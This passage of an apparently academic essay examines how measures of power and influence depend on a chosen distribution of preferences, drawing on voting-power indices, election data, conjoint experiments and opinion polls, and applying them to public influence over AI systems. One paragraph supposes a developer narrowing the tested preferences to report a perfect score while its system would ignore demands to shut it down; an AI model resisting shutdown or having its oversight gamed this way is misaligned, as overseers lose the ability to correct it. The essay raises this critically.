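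The paper's central finding is that specificity is not well defined without a probability distribution over the states of the cause. With the observed distribution, specificity measures actual difference-making, and with the maximum-entropy distribution, the most spread-out one available, it measures potential difference-making. If the cause has a finite number of states and there are no other constraints, the maximum-entropy distribution gives them equal weights. When Kamala's menu has a dance film and a fight film, equal weights on her two moods give a specificity of 1 bit. If she wants dancing nine evenings in ten, the observed distribution gives 0.47 bits.

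One weakness of mutual information as a measure of influence is that it doesn't reflect how far the outcome moves. Suppose residents' wishes about the water price take seven equally likely values, and the AI system that sets the price responds to each with a different price. The mutual information is about 2.8 bits whether those prices are a euro apart or a thousandth of a euro apart. It would also be at its maximum for a system that always did the opposite of what people asked.

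### Whether power depends on preferences at all

Voting theorists have had a sharper version of this argument. Matthew Braham and Manfred Holler argue that a measure of someone's power must leave out her preferences altogether. Their article is also a chapter of Braham (2004), *Essays on Power, Freedom, and Success*. They criticize, among others, Napel and Widgrén, whose measure uses predictions of how players with given preferences would act.

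In one disputed case, a federal government needs the approval of at least one of two provinces to pass a law. It makes one province a take-it-or-leave-it offer of almost nothing for its support. The province accepts because the government could otherwise turn to the other province. Napel and Widgrén conclude that the provinces have almost no power. The traditional Banzhaf index, which counts how often a player's support would decide the outcome, gives the government 3/4 and each province 1/4.

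Braham and Holler start from the premise that power is a "generic ability" to affect outcomes. Someone has this ability if she has an action available that would make a difference in some circumstances. The rules of the game fix which actions she has and where they lead, so they are enough to determine her power. Her preferences show which action she will choose, but not which ones she could choose, so a measure of her power should ignore them.

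They give three arguments for this. First, not wanting to do something is different from being unable to do it. Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island with a novel and a Wagner DVD, is able to watch the Wagner even if he can't stand it. Second, if a phobia made him truly unable to watch it, that action should be removed from the rules, which again leaves no role for preferences. Third, an ability exists whether or not anyone uses it. Salt is soluble even if it never touches water, and the US Congress can override a veto even if the president never issues one. They accept that preferences help predict what people will do with their power, and they set aside the separate question of how other players' preferences affect that power.

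Napel and Widgrén (2005), in *The Possibility of a Preference-Based Power Index*, agree that power concerns possible outcomes, not the satisfaction people get from them. But they argue that the rules alone don't determine which outcomes a player could bring about, because other players respond to what they think she wants. For example, Muammar Gaddafi's preferences affected what he could buy with Libya's oil money, because other governments' willingness to let him import chemicals and machine parts depended on what they believed he would do with them. Robinson Crusoe is a poor test of this claim because there is nobody on the island to respond to him.

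Napel and Widgrén also criticize the distinction between being unwilling and being unable. Braham and Holler would count the lift as an option for someone who always takes the stairs for exercise, but not for a claustrophobic person. Yet aversion shades into phobia gradually, with no natural cutoff. Properties such as solubility also come in degrees. Some salts are more soluble than others, and plutonium and the xenon isotope that hospitals use in lung scans are both carcinogenic, though only plutonium is a serious danger. Similarly, showing that a player has power in some circumstances doesn't show how much she has. To measure that, a researcher has to weight the circumstances, and Napel and Widgrén would give no weight to any that cannot arise when players act strategically.

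The point about weights is the hardest for Braham and Holler to answer, because their preferred indices use weights too. The Banzhaf index is equivalent to the Penrose index, so it gives every combination of the other players' votes equal weight. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices*, complain that conclusions drawn from such equal weights depend heavily on how the analyst divides up the possible states of the world. So even when power is defined without preferences, its measured value still depends on a distribution.

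But Napel and Widgrén's approach can hide abilities that matter. Suppose a city could switch off the AI system that runs its traffic lights, but never would, because the roads would jam. Braham and Holler would say the city has the power to switch it off. This power makes no difference under a strategic measure that includes only the preferences residents are likely to have. Both results are correct and useful to a city council.

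Much of the dispute is about support, meaning which preferences the distribution allows. Saying that a player could take an action is close to saying that she would take it under some preference, so ignoring her actual preference has much the same effect as allowing all the others. Napel and Widgrén themselves suggest that one could weight a player's alternative actions using the preferences that would make each one her best choice. De Luca (2025), in *Mapping Power Relations*, similarly treats power as a property of the whole mapping from preferences to equilibria, not of any single point on it. Settling the support still leaves the problem in the Gaddafi case. Others may react to a change of preference if they can see it coming, so a researcher has to specify whether the supposed change is public or a surprise.

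### A measure built from other people's preferences

Görlach and Motz (2024), in *A General Measure of Bargaining Power for Non-cooperative Games*, acknowledge that the researcher must judge which hypothetical preferences are relevant, and they try to stop that judgement from affecting the result. One of their five axioms requires that a player's score stay the same when the researcher adds further hypothetical preferences to the list. Only the preferences that players in the game actually hold can then matter, so Görlach and Motz test a player's power by giving her each of the other players' preferences in turn.

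Their other axioms fix the scale. A player whose preferences never affect the outcome scores 0. A player scores 1 if, given what the others want, the outcome always follows her preferences as fully as if everyone shared them. If a lottery decides which of several games the players will play, a player's score is the average of her scores in those games, provided that the players would do equally well in each of them if they all agreed. And if a small change of preference in one game has the same effect as a large change in another, the score is proportionally higher in the first. Together the axioms allow only one formula:

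$$\rho_n = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{m} \frac{v_n(\text{actual}) - v_n(n \to m)}{v_n(\text{all} \to n) - v_n(\text{all} \to m)}$$

Here $v_n$ is player $n$'s payoff, always judged by her actual preference. The numerator is what she would lose if she acted on player $m$'s preference instead of her own. The denominator is what she would lose if everyone moved from her preference to $m$'s, which is the most such a change could matter. The sum runs over the $K$ preferences that differ from hers.

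In one of their examples, two players must agree on a number. Player 1 wants 1, player 2 wants 2, and the result is 2.5 if they don't agree. Player 1 makes a single offer, and player 2 accepts anything from 1.5 upwards, so the result is 1.5. If player 1's ideal moves slightly, she still offers 1.5, so she has no power as measured by the local slope. If she takes on player 2's ideal, the result moves by 0.5, to 2. It would move by 1 if both players went from wanting 1 to wanting 2, so she scores 0.5.

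The measure also distinguishes luck from power. In another example, a player receives a whole cake with probability 0.9, whatever anyone wants, and otherwise has to accept or reject the other player's proposal. On average she gets 90% of the cake, but her score is 0. Scores can be negative when a player's attempt to get what she wants moves the outcome further from it.

Even with the axiom about extra preferences, the measure still depends on the support, because a new player brings a new preference. If the first example also includes a bystander who has no say and whose ideal is 1.5, we must also test player 1 with the bystander's preference. With an ideal of 1.5 she would still offer 1.5, so this test gives 0, and her measured power falls from 0.5 to 0.25, the average of 0.5 and 0.

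If the two players are the public and an AI system, the only counterfactual preference for the public is the system's objective. This comparison is natural because it shows how much better people do by their own standards than they would if they shared that objective. But if the objective is close to what people want now, the measure tests only a small change in preferences. If the objective and people's current preferences are identical, the formula divides zero by zero.

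To judge rules independently of present preferences, Görlach and Motz average their score over a distribution of preferences. In voting games, one distribution gives the Banzhaf index, and another gives its main rival, the Shapley–Shubik index. Both indices are therefore also preference-based measures with particular weights, although Braham and Holler defend them as free of preferences.

### Predicting influence and judging institutions

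For the Council of Ministers, Napel and Widgrén advise using known preferences for forecasts and a veil of ignorance for judging the rules. The same advice applies to which preferences to include, as well as how to weight them. A forecast, or an account of who shaped a past agreement, needs a narrow range of preferences. Görlach and Motz suggest that their measure could help a court divide compensation among the members of a cartel, a question about firms with known interests in one negotiation. In an earlier version of the paper, Görlach and Motz (2023) used an estimated model of bargaining to compare the influence of the EU's institutions on its laws. Including preferences that no European government has ever held would make such estimates worse. If opinion might shift over the period of the forecast, the natural extension is Arrow's approach, which assigns probabilities to the preferences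 people may come to have.

Judging an institution requires a distribution that covers a wider range of preferences, because institutions outlast the preferences of the people who set them up. A constitution that works only while citizens agree with their government has a serious flaw, which a forecast based on today's opinions would miss. The same applies to an AI system that a state intends to use for decades and can't easily replace. In these cases, Braham and Holler are right that what people could achieve matters even if they are unlikely to try.

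The support can also be too wide. Suppose an AI system that allocates hospital beds refuses to deny treatment to a religious minority, whoever asks. If every logically possible preference counts, this refusal lowers the public's measured influence, and a system that would comply scores higher. Restricting the support to reasonable preferences avoids this, but then somebody has to decide what is reasonable, which is Sugden's objection about authority. A developer could classify demands to shut its system down as unreasonable and report a perfect score even if the system would ignore them. Anyone who uses a restricted support should therefore publish the excluded preferences and what the system would do in response to each.

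## Uniform priors

Once a researcher has decided which preferences to include, the simplest choice is to weight them equally. A uniform prior needs no data on what people want and seems to favour nobody. Voting theorists have used equal weights since Lionel Penrose proposed his measure of voting power in 1946, so their literature contains the most careful defence of the practice and the best evidence against it.

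### The case for equal weights

Felsenthal and Machover (2003) defend the uniform prior in *A Priori Voting Power*. They define a priori power as the part of a voter's influence that comes from the decision rule alone. Their example is the Council of Ministers in 1958, when France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands two each, and Luxembourg one. A proposal needed 12 votes. If all 64 combinations of yes and no votes are equally likely, as Penrose assumed, the chance that a country could reverse the result by changing its vote is 5/16 for France, 3/16 for Belgium and 0 for Luxembourg. Luxembourg's single vote could never raise the total from 11 to 12, because the other countries' votes always added up to an even number.

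One argument for the equal weights is based on ignorance. Under the principle of insufficient reason, possibilities should be given the same probability when there are no grounds for thinking one more likely than another. The American lawyer John Banzhaf, who reinvented Penrose's measure in the 1960s, argued that all voting combinations are equally possible a priori, so "any objective measure of voting power must treat them as equally significant".

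The ignorance can also be deliberate, as when Napel and Widgrén recommend judging the Council's voting weights from behind a veil of ignorance. Felsenthal and Machover, who also use the veil, compare the equality it produces to equality before the law. The Council's 1995 rules gave its four largest members ten votes each, but were not meant to give them equal diplomatic skill or equal allies.

The economist Dennis Leech argues for equal weights without relying on the principle of insufficient reason. He reasons that every voter has the right to vote either way, so every possible combination of votes should count, however unlikely it is.

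Felsenthal and Machover also make the stronger claim that equal weights give the best available estimate of actual power over the long term, when nobody can foresee the issues or the alliances. They accept that equal weights do not describe known voters on known issues. The claim about long-term power can be tested, unlike the arguments from impartiality.

### Equal weights on what?

Suppose Anna and two other people vote yes or no on a proposal, and the majority wins. Anna's vote decides the result only when the other two disagree. They can vote in four ways: both yes, both no, or one of each in either order. If these four have equal weight, Anna is decisive half the time. But a researcher could instead give equal weight to each possible number of yes votes among the other two (0, 1 or 2), which makes Anna decisive a third of the time. Both calculations treat yes and no alike and treat all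 the voters alike.

Giving equal weight to every possible list of votes is equivalent to assuming that each voter tosses a fair coin, which is the assumption behind the Penrose–Banzhaf index. Giving equal weight to every possible total instead yields the Shapley–Shubik index, published in 1954. *Voting Power* (Napel 2017), a survey of the field, describes several ways to derive the Shapley–Shubik index. In one, all voters have the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. If each voter's probability is instead drawn separately from the same range, the result is the Penrose–Banzhaf index. So the two indices can share the same uniform prior for each individual and differ only in whether people's views are correlated.

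In a small committee this hardly matters. Napel gives the example of five voters with weights of 35, 20, 15, 15 and 15 who need 51 to pass a proposal. The largest voter has 45% of the power on the Shapley–Shubik index and 44% on the Banzhaf index, once its scores are rescaled to add up to 100%. In a large electorate, however, the gap is enormous. The chance that one vote decides an election between two parties is approximately

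$$\Pr(\text{decisive}) \approx \frac{p(0.5)}{n}$$

Here $n$ is the number of voters, and $p(0.5)$ is the probability density of one party's vote share at exactly one half, which is high if the result is likely to be very close. If each voter flips a fair coin, the vote share has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, so in a large electorate nearly all the probability is close to one half. The density there is $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$, and the chance of being decisive is $\sqrt{2/(\pi n)}$. With a million voters that is about 0.0008, or 1 in 1,250. If the vote share is instead equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, the density is 1 and the chance is $1/n$, or one in a million, which is about 800 times smaller than with fair coins.

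The choice of prior can matter even more when measuring the influence of people as a whole. Take the linear system $Y = H + A$ again, and let $H$ be the average wish of a million residents on a scale from 0 to 1. Let the AI system's objective $A$ be uniform on the same scale. If the average wish is also uniform, the residents' share of the variance is 50%. If instead each resident's wish is uniform and independent of the others, their differences mostly cancel out, and the average almost never leaves the interval from 0.499 to 0.501. The residents' share is then about one millionth. An analyst who gives each person an independent uniform prior will therefore find almost no collective influence, even though under either prior the outcome would rise by 0.1 if every resident wanted 0.1 more.

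### Relabelling the scale

A uniform prior on a continuous scale also depends on which quantity the scale measures. Suppose a traffic system sets the speed limit on a ring road, and residents might want any limit from 30 to 120 km/h. A uniform prior over speed gives a probability of one third that they want a limit below 60 km/h. The same limits can be expressed as travel times, from half a minute to two minutes per kilometre. A uniform prior over travel time gives a probability of two thirds, because limits below 60 km/h correspond to times between one and two minutes, which make up two thirds of that range.

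Suppose the system sets the limit residents want up to 60 km/h and never sets a higher one. The local slope is 1 below 60 and 0 above it in either unit. Its average is one third with equal weights on speeds and two thirds with equal weights on times. For a second system that sets the limit residents want above 60 km/h and never sets a lower one, the average is two thirds with equal weights on speeds and one third with equal weights on times. So which system gives residents more influence depends on the unit.

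Felsenthal and Machover acknowledge the general problem in a footnote: if a quantity is uniformly distributed, a nonlinear function of it cannot be. A uniform distribution stays uniform when kilometres are converted to miles, but not when speeds are converted to times. They are replying to Max Albert, who had argued that nobody should still be using the principle of insufficient reason. They answer that it remains safe where there are finitely many clearly distinct and indivisible possibilities, such as the 64 combinations of votes in the Council. This also gives them a reason to put equal weights on lists of votes rather than on totals, because totals can be divisible. With two voters, for example, a total of one yes vote covers two different lists. But equal weights on lists imply that voters decide independently of one another, and election results can show whether they do.

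### Testing the coin model

If a million voters tossed coins to choose between two parties, the margin would have a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. Gelman, Katz and Tuerlinckx (2002), in *The Mathematics and Statistics of Voting Power*, point out that real elections of this size usually have much larger margins. They also found that about 500 of roughly 20,000 contested US House elections over a century ended within 1,000 votes. If 100,000 people had tossed coins in each of the 20,000 elections, nearly all would have been that close.

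Fair coins also imply that elections get closer as electorates grow. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, tested this with the presidential vote in every US state from 1960 to 2000. They fitted a curve of the form

$$\text{margin} = c\, n^{\alpha}$$

where $n$ is the number of voters in the state and $c$ is a constant. The coin model predicts an exponent $\alpha$ of −0.5. If size made no difference, $\alpha$ would be 0. The best fit was −0.16. In 2000, California had 38 times as many voters as Vermont, so with fair coins its typical margin would be about a sixth of Vermont's. With an exponent of −0.16 it would be more than half.

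They repeated the analysis for both chambers of US state legislatures from 1984 to 1990, the US House from 1896 to 1992, the US Senate from 1988 to 1996, and national elections in Europe from 1950 to 1998, excluding races in which the loser got less than 10% of the vote. Every exponent was closer to 0 than to −0.5, and the results overall were roughly consistent with −0.1.

Their explanation is that votes move together. A recession or a scandal shifts opinion across a whole region or country, so adding more voters does not average it away. To check this, they took the presidential vote in each congressional district, shifted the results so that every year was a national tie, and assigned the districts to states at random. This removed the national, regional and state swings and left everything else in place. The fitted exponent was then −0.494, almost exactly the −0.5 predicted by independent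 coin flips. So the square-root formula is correct for independent votes but not for real elections, where votes are correlated.

Election forecasts lead to the same conclusion. A forecast gives the vote share directly, and its uncertainty does not shrink much in larger states, so the chance of being decisive falls roughly in proportion to $1/n$. Gelman and colleagues illustrate this with an election among 10,000 voters in which a party is forecast to get 52% of the vote, with a standard error of 3 percentage points. They print the chance that one vote is decisive as $1.84/n$, but this does not follow from their inputs. For a normal distribution with those values, the density at one half is

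$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}\times 0.03}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{0.02}{0.03}\right)^2\right) \approx 10.6$$

so the chance is about $10.6/n$, or 1 in 940. The printed formula has 0.05 where the distance between 52% and 50% should be, but even that gives about $3.3/n$. The error does not affect their argument, which depends only on the division by $n$.

| Assumption about the vote share | Chance of being decisive, 10,000 voters | Chance of being decisive, 1,000,000 voters |
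|---|---|---|
| Every voter tosses a fair coin | 1 in 125 | 1 in 1,250 |
| Forecast of 52%, standard error 3 points | 1 in 940 | 1 in 94,000 |
| Every vote share equally likely | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The forecast lies between the two uniform priors, but it shrinks with size in the same way as the second. The rate of shrinkage affects how votes should be allocated among countries. Penrose reasoned that if a citizen's chance of swinging her country's vote falls with the square root of its population, the country's weight in an international assembly should rise with the square root, so a nation of 400 million should have ten times as many votes as a nation of 4 million. If the chance falls in proportion to $1/n$, the larger nation should have a hundred times as many. An exponent of −0.1 for the margin implies weights proportional to the population to the power 0.9, or about 63 times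 as many. Gelman and colleagues mention this last rule but hesitate to recommend it, because simple proportionality is close to it and easier to explain.

### Does it matter that the weights are unrealistic?

Defenders of a priori power answer that it is not meant to predict anything and that its purpose, in Felsenthal and Machover's words, is "not descriptive but prescriptive". The sociologist James Coleman, who independently reinvented the measure in 1971, said that equal weights suited the analysis of formal power but gave no basis for predicting what a voting body would do.

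Gelman and colleagues agree that a constitution should ignore passing political patterns, and note that nobody proposes giving Utah and Massachusetts extra electoral votes because they are far from the political centre. But they think a rule for general use should fit the patterns found in every electoral system they examined. In reply to Leech, they argue that counting all voters equally is different from counting all combinations of votes equally. A model can treat every voter the same and still allow neighbours to vote alike, and such models can put a voter's chance of being decisive at $1/\sqrt{n}$, $1/n$ or anything in between. A designer behind the veil of ignorance can know that regions swing without knowing which way a particular region will swing.

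This is a strong objection to the square-root rule, and it also undermines the claim about long-term estimates, at least for elections. They did not study votes inside the Council. It does not affect the finding about Luxembourg, whose vote could not have changed a result however the combinations of votes were weighted. Any distribution that gives every combination some weight will give a country zero influence if and only if its vote can never matter. A uniform prior is therefore a good way to find out whether someone has any influence, but a much less reliable way to measure how much.

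### An agenda setter and five voters

The range of preferences matters as much as the weights, as a small example from Napel and Widgrén shows. An agenda setter proposes a policy on a scale from 0 to 1, and five voters accept or reject it. The proposal needs four votes, and if it fails the policy stays at 0. All six have ideal points on the scale.

A voter accepts any policy up to twice her ideal point. A voter with an ideal of 0.2, for example, accepts anything up to 0.4, which is as far from her ideal as 0 is. The setter can lose one vote and still pass her proposal, so the voter with the second-lowest ideal limits what she can propose. She proposes her own ideal if it is at most twice that voter's, and otherwise proposes twice that voter's ideal. With a setter at 0.7 and voters at 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, the policy is 0.4.

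In this situation the setter has no influence as measured by the local slope, because a slightly different ideal would not change her proposal. The voter at 0.2 has a slope of 2, since raising her ideal by 0.01 would raise the policy by 0.02. The other four voters have a slope of 0. If the second-lowest voter were at 0.4, the setter would get her ideal policy of 0.7 and have a slope of 1, while all five voters would have a slope of 0.

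Napel and Widgrén draw the ideal points of all six people independently and uniformly from 0 to 1. The setter gets her way with probability 0.625, which is also her ex ante influence. With probability 0.375 the second-lowest voter limits her. Each of the five voters is equally likely to be that person, so a voter's ex ante influence is $0.375 \times 1/5 \times 2 = 0.15$. Napel and Widgrén conclude that the setter has more than four times the influence of any single voter. If the five voters act as one body with the second-lowest ideal point, its influence is 0.75, slightly more than the setter's.

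Other ranges give very different results for the same procedure:

| Ideal points | Setter | Each voter |
|---|---|---|
| All six anywhere from 0 to 1 | 0.625 | 0.15 |
| All five voters above 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| All five voters below 0.1, setter above 0.5 | 0 | 0.4 |

If every voter's ideal is above 0.5, they will all accept anything the setter could want. If every voter's ideal is below 0.1, they will accept nothing above 0.2, and the setter is always held back. The weights can be uniform within each row, so readers cannot tell from "we used a uniform prior" which row applies. No voter has the average slope of 0.15, since each voter's slope is either 0 or 2.

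An AI system that drafts a budget for a council to approve would be in the setter's position. If the councillors mostly want more change than the system does, they could approve its drafts for years without affecting their content. A uniform prior over the whole scale would still give the council a score of 0.75.

### Success under a uniform prior

The voter who limits the setter has a lot of influence but gets little from it. The policy ends up exactly as far from her ideal as the old one was. This is one reason why an index of success can give a different result from an index of influence, even with the same weights. Bernard Steunenberg, Dieter Schmidtchen and Christian Koboldt's 1999 index, the one that ranks the gang leader's little brother above the boys who vote, is

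$$\Psi_i = \frac{\Delta_d - \Delta_i}{\Delta_d}$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the average distance between player $i$'s ideal point and the outcome, and $\Delta_d$ is the same average for someone who has no say. They too assumed independent, uniform ideal points, and hoped that averaging over many situations would cancel out luck.

With uniform ideal points, the formula gives about 0.65 for the setter and 0.09 for each of the five voters. These figures resemble the measures of influence, but a friend of the setter who shared all her wishes and had no vote would also get 0.65.

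The two ideas coincide in one special case. Penrose showed that if every voter tosses a fair coin, a voter's chance of being on the winning side is one half plus half the voter's power. In the 1958 Council, France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible combinations of votes, which is 21/32, or one half plus half of 5/16. Luxembourg was on the winning side in 32, or one half, so its power was zero. *Myths and Meanings of Voting Power* (Felsenthal and Machover, 2000) proves that the Steunenberg index equals the Banzhaf measure times a constant if voters choose between a random proposal and a random status quo, all ideal points are independent and uniform, and the set of possible policies is perfectly symmetric, like the points on a circle.

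A scale from 0 to 1 isn't symmetric in this sense. Someone in the middle is on average 0.25 away from a randomly drawn policy, and someone at either end is 0.5 away, so a uniform prior on the scale favours moderates. Felsenthal and Machover conclude that uniform variables are not enough to represent ignorance, because the shape of the space also carries information. That is correct, but their remedy is rarely available, since policies such as tax rates and speed limits don't lie on a circle. Felsenthal and Machover take the proof as further support for the Banzhaf measure, while Napel and Widgrén stress how much it assumes, because the conditions that make the index match the Penrose measure also remove all strategy from it.

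### The same problem in survey experiments

Researchers who run conjoint experiments have faced the same default. In these experiments, respondents choose between two invented profiles, such as two candidates for office, whose attributes the researcher assigns at random. Researchers usually estimate how one attribute affects the chance that respondents choose a profile. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines this effect as an average over the joint distribution of all the other attributes. So a conjoint estimate, like ex ante influence, is an average response that needs weights.

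In *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis*, de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai reviewed articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% used uniform distributions for every attribute. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason for their choice in the main text. The 2014 paper that introduced the measure had recommended the uniform distribution unless there was a strong reason to prefer another.

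To see whether this matters, they reanalysed an experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 Americans each compared ten pairs of candidates. The candidates varied in 13 attributes, including age, party and position on abortion. With equal weights, being a woman lowered a candidate's chance of being chosen by 1.25 percentage points. Nearly all of this effect came from presidential candidates. The reduction was 2.42 points for them and 0.09 points for congressional candidates, where the confidence interval for the effect ran from −1.71 to 1.48. Ono and Burden concluded that discrimination occurred mostly in presidential elections.

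Equal weights had filled the experiment with kinds of candidates that are rare in reality. Two thirds of the Republican profiles were neutral on abortion or in favour of abortion rights, but of the 296 Republican legislators in the Congress of 2017–2019, one was in favour and two were neutral. The average effect of being a woman had been near zero with equal weights. When de la Cuesta and colleagues instead weighted the profiles by the attributes of real legislators, women had a disadvantage if they ran for Congress as Republicans and an advantage if they ran as Democrats.

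The result for presidential candidates barely changed. This fits a formula in the paper, in which the gap between the uniform estimate and the reweighted one depends on how far the real distribution is from uniform and how much the effect of one attribute depends on the others. If either is zero, there is no gap. The real distribution for presidential candidates was just as far from uniform, but the effect of being a woman depended little on a candidate's other attributes.

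De la Cuesta and colleagues accept that the weights need not always come from the real world. Some experiments test tax plans that no legislature would pass, because a theory makes predictions about them. For such cases they recommend trying several distributions and giving a reason for each, as they do in their second example. It uses Peterson's experiment on how much voters rely on party labels, in which respondents saw each fact about a candidate other than party a little over half the time. De la Cuesta and colleagues defined one setting in which voters see each of these facts 20% of the time and another in which they see each 80% of the time, to show how the effect of a shared party changes with how much voters know.

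## Historical variation

De la Cuesta and colleagues replaced equal weights with weights based on the attributes of legislators in office. Similarly, an analyst of human influence can base the weights on what a population has wanted in the past. Here, "historical" can mean past levels of opinion, past changes from one year to the next, or the errors a forecaster would have made by extending a trend.

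### Three spreads from one series

Gallup has asked Americans since 1996 whether the law should recognise same-sex marriages as valid. The share who said yes rose from 42% in 2004 to 69% in 2024 (Gallup, 2025). Taking one reading a year over that period gives three different spreads.

The readings have a standard deviation of 11.8 points. Using this figure assumes that opinion could return to anywhere it has been since 2004. Year-to-year changes have a standard deviation of 3.8 points, which suits an analyst who asks what people might want next year. A straight line fitted to the readings rises by 1.8 points a year, and the readings deviate from it by 3.2 points. Using the 3.2-point figure means treating the rise as expected and counting only departures from it.

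Suppose an AI system moves policy by one unit for every point that opinion moves, and the other drivers have a standard deviation of 5 points. The variance share then depends heavily on which spread the analyst picks:

| Historical distribution | Standard deviation | Preferences it covers for 2025 | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past levels | 11.8 points | 37% to 71% in favour | 85% |
| Past yearly changes, added to the 2024 level | 3.8 points | 63% to 78% in favour | 37% |
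| Deviations from the trend, added to the trend | 3.2 points | 69% to 80% in favour | 29% |

The three distributions differ in which preferences they cover as well as in how much they vary. Nearly all the past levels lie below the 2024 figure, while the deviations from the trend lie almost entirely above that figure. If the system responds differently to a more conservative public than to a more liberal one, the local slope and the response ratio will also differ between the rows.

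The third figure is probably too small, because the line was fitted with hindsight. Extended to 2026, it predicts 77% in favour. Gallup (2026) instead reports a slight decline every year since 2024, so the forecast missed by more than 8 points, over two and a half times the supposed typical error. Measuring real forecast errors requires refitting the trend for each year, using only the polls available at the time.

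Some of the variation also comes from the polls rather than from changes in public opinion. The difference between two random samples of 1,000 people has a standard deviation of about 2.2 points even if nobody has changed their mind, which could account for a third of the variance in the yearly changes. Question order may matter more. In May 2004, when the marriage question came after others on gay rights, 42% said yes. When it did not, Gallup got 33% in March and 32% in July of that year.

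Public opinion sometimes changes a lot in a year. Gallup (2026) found that 55% of Americans wanted less immigration in June 2024 and 30% a year later. The share has ranged from 28% to 65% in Gallup's readings since 1965, so the drop in that one year equaled about two thirds of the full range.

### The case for the record

The best argument for historical weights is that people have actually held these preferences. Nobody has to decide which wishes are reasonable, so Sugden's objection about authority has less force. Historical weights also avoid two defects of uniform priors. First, the result doesn't depend on the unit of measurement. A request for a limit of 50 km/h is also a request for 1.2 minutes per kilometre, so a traffic system would grant the same share of past requests in either unit. Second, if people's views tend to move together, the record contains that correlation, which the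 coin model leaves out.

An analyst can also compare past preferences with later outcomes. In *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy*, Page and Shapiro (1983) compared opinion and policy in the United States from 1935 to 1979. They found that policy often changed in the same direction as opinion, especially after large, lasting shifts on prominent issues, and that opinion affected policy more than policy affected opinion. But they warned against concluding that the American system is responsive throughout. A uniform prior doesn't allow this check, because no government has faced most of the preferences it includes.

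However, the check needs many issues. The marriage series has more than twenty readings but only one national outcome, because the Supreme Court settled the question for the whole country in 2015. A court ruling is also poorly suited to measuring the influence of public opinion.

### Large shifts that nobody has tested

Page and Shapiro returned to the subject in 1992 and concluded that American opinion is mostly stable. They counted a change only if it reached six percentage points. Barabas, in *Reassessing Public Opinion Stability*, objects that this cutoff ignores sample size. The smallest statistically significant difference is about six points between two polls of 500 people but about three between two polls of 2,000, so the rule would discard real changes.

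His correction adds only small changes to the record. Other evidence also suggests that opinion usually moves slowly. In the first two decades of the General Social Survey, which has tracked American attitudes since 1972, about a third of the trends were flat and another quarter followed a straight line. Even in the marriage series, which shows one of the major shifts in modern opinion, only two of the twenty yearly changes reached six points.

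Historical weights can make a tightly limited system look almost perfectly responsive if it treats small and large requests differently. Suppose an AI system sets a public budget and follows changes in what residents want, but moves at most 5 points from last year's budget. If residents' wishes changed by the same amounts as the twenty yearly changes in the marriage series, the system would do exactly what they asked in eighteen of the twenty years. If residents then wanted a change of 30 points, it would give them 5, a response ratio of one sixth.

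Sampling preferences from historical variation can also hide influence. A legislature might ignore small movements in the polls as noise and act only on large ones, which would fit Page and Shapiro's finding about large, lasting shifts. An analyst who sampled yearly changes, most of them small, would conclude that the legislature hardly responds to the public.

Using past levels of opinion brings back larger differences, since the marriage series spans 34 points between its lowest and highest readings. But those readings are 17 years apart, and much else changed in between, including who governed and what other countries did. A large difference in past opinion therefore usually comes with large differences in the other drivers, which makes it harder to tell which driver moved the outcome.

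### Citizens and elites who want the same things

Even in a single year, one group's preferences are hard to separate from another's. In *Testing Theories of American Politics*, Gilens and Page (2014) assembled 1,779 proposed changes to US federal policy that a national survey had asked the public about between 1981 and 2002. For each change, they estimated the share of people in favour at the median income and at the 90th percentile, which they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded whether the government adopted the change within four years. Their variation is therefore across issues rather than across years on one issue.

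Across these proposals, the preferences of ordinary and affluent citizens had a correlation of 0.78. Policy that follows the preferences of the affluent will therefore usually seem to follow those of ordinary citizens too. An analyst who leaves the affluent out of the model will credit ordinary citizens with influence they may not have.

Including both groups removes the bias but reduces precision. At a correlation of 0.78, only 39% of the variance in ordinary citizens' preferences is independent of what the affluent want. The 1,779 cases therefore provide about as much information about citizens' separate effect as 700 cases would if the groups' views were unrelated. The useful cases are those where the groups disagree, and the historical record contains relatively few of them.

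Gilens and Page measured the positions of business groups by counting which powerful organisations backed or opposed each proposal. This measure had a correlation of −0.10 with the preferences of ordinary citizens and −0.02 with those of the affluent, so the influence of business lobbies is statistically easier to isolate in these data.

### Outside the observed range

An analyst can still use a fitted model to estimate what would happen if opinion moved further than it ever has, or if citizens and elites disagreed more sharply. *The Dangers of Extreme Counterfactuals* (King and Zeng 2006) explains why such estimates may be unreliable. A model fitted to American data can estimate with fair certainty how far a president's approval would fall if inflation rose by 2 percentage points. The same model will also produce an estimate for a rise of 200 points, but that estimate comes from the assumed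 shape of the curve and not from the data.

The confidence interval doesn't reveal this. It gets wider further from the data, but it is calculated on the assumption that the model is right everywhere. King and Zeng instead compare two models that fit the data about equally well and derive a limit on how far apart their predictions can be:

$$|g_1(x) - g_2(x)| \le (L_1 + L_2)\,|x - x^*|$$

Here $g_1(x)$ and $g_2(x)$ are the two models' predictions for a counterfactual preference $x$, and $x^*$ is the centre of the data, where the models agree. $L_1$ and $L_2$ are the steepest slopes each model allows. The possible disagreement grows in proportion to the distance from the data.

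Suppose opinion has always stayed between 40 and 60 on some scale, and policy has matched it exactly. One model has policy matching opinion everywhere, and another has it matching opinion up to 65 and then staying at 65. Both fit every past observation perfectly, but if opinion reached 90, the first predicts a policy of 90 and the second a policy of 65. With slopes of at most 1 and a centre of 50, the formula allows a gap of up to 80. This is an upper bound, and the actual gap may be much smaller, as it is here.

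The proof also assumes that neither model jumps. A system violates this assumption if it ignores public demand up to some threshold and then completely switches policy. Two models with different thresholds can differ greatly just outside the data. AI systems with hard-coded limits or refusal rules may well behave like this.

Extreme cases are harder to notice when there are several groups. A proposal favoured by 80% of ordinary citizens is unremarkable, and so is one favoured by 20% of the affluent. But because the two groups' preferences are correlated, a proposal with both features may be far from any in the historical record. Such proposals matter most for judging whether the public could prevail against an elite.

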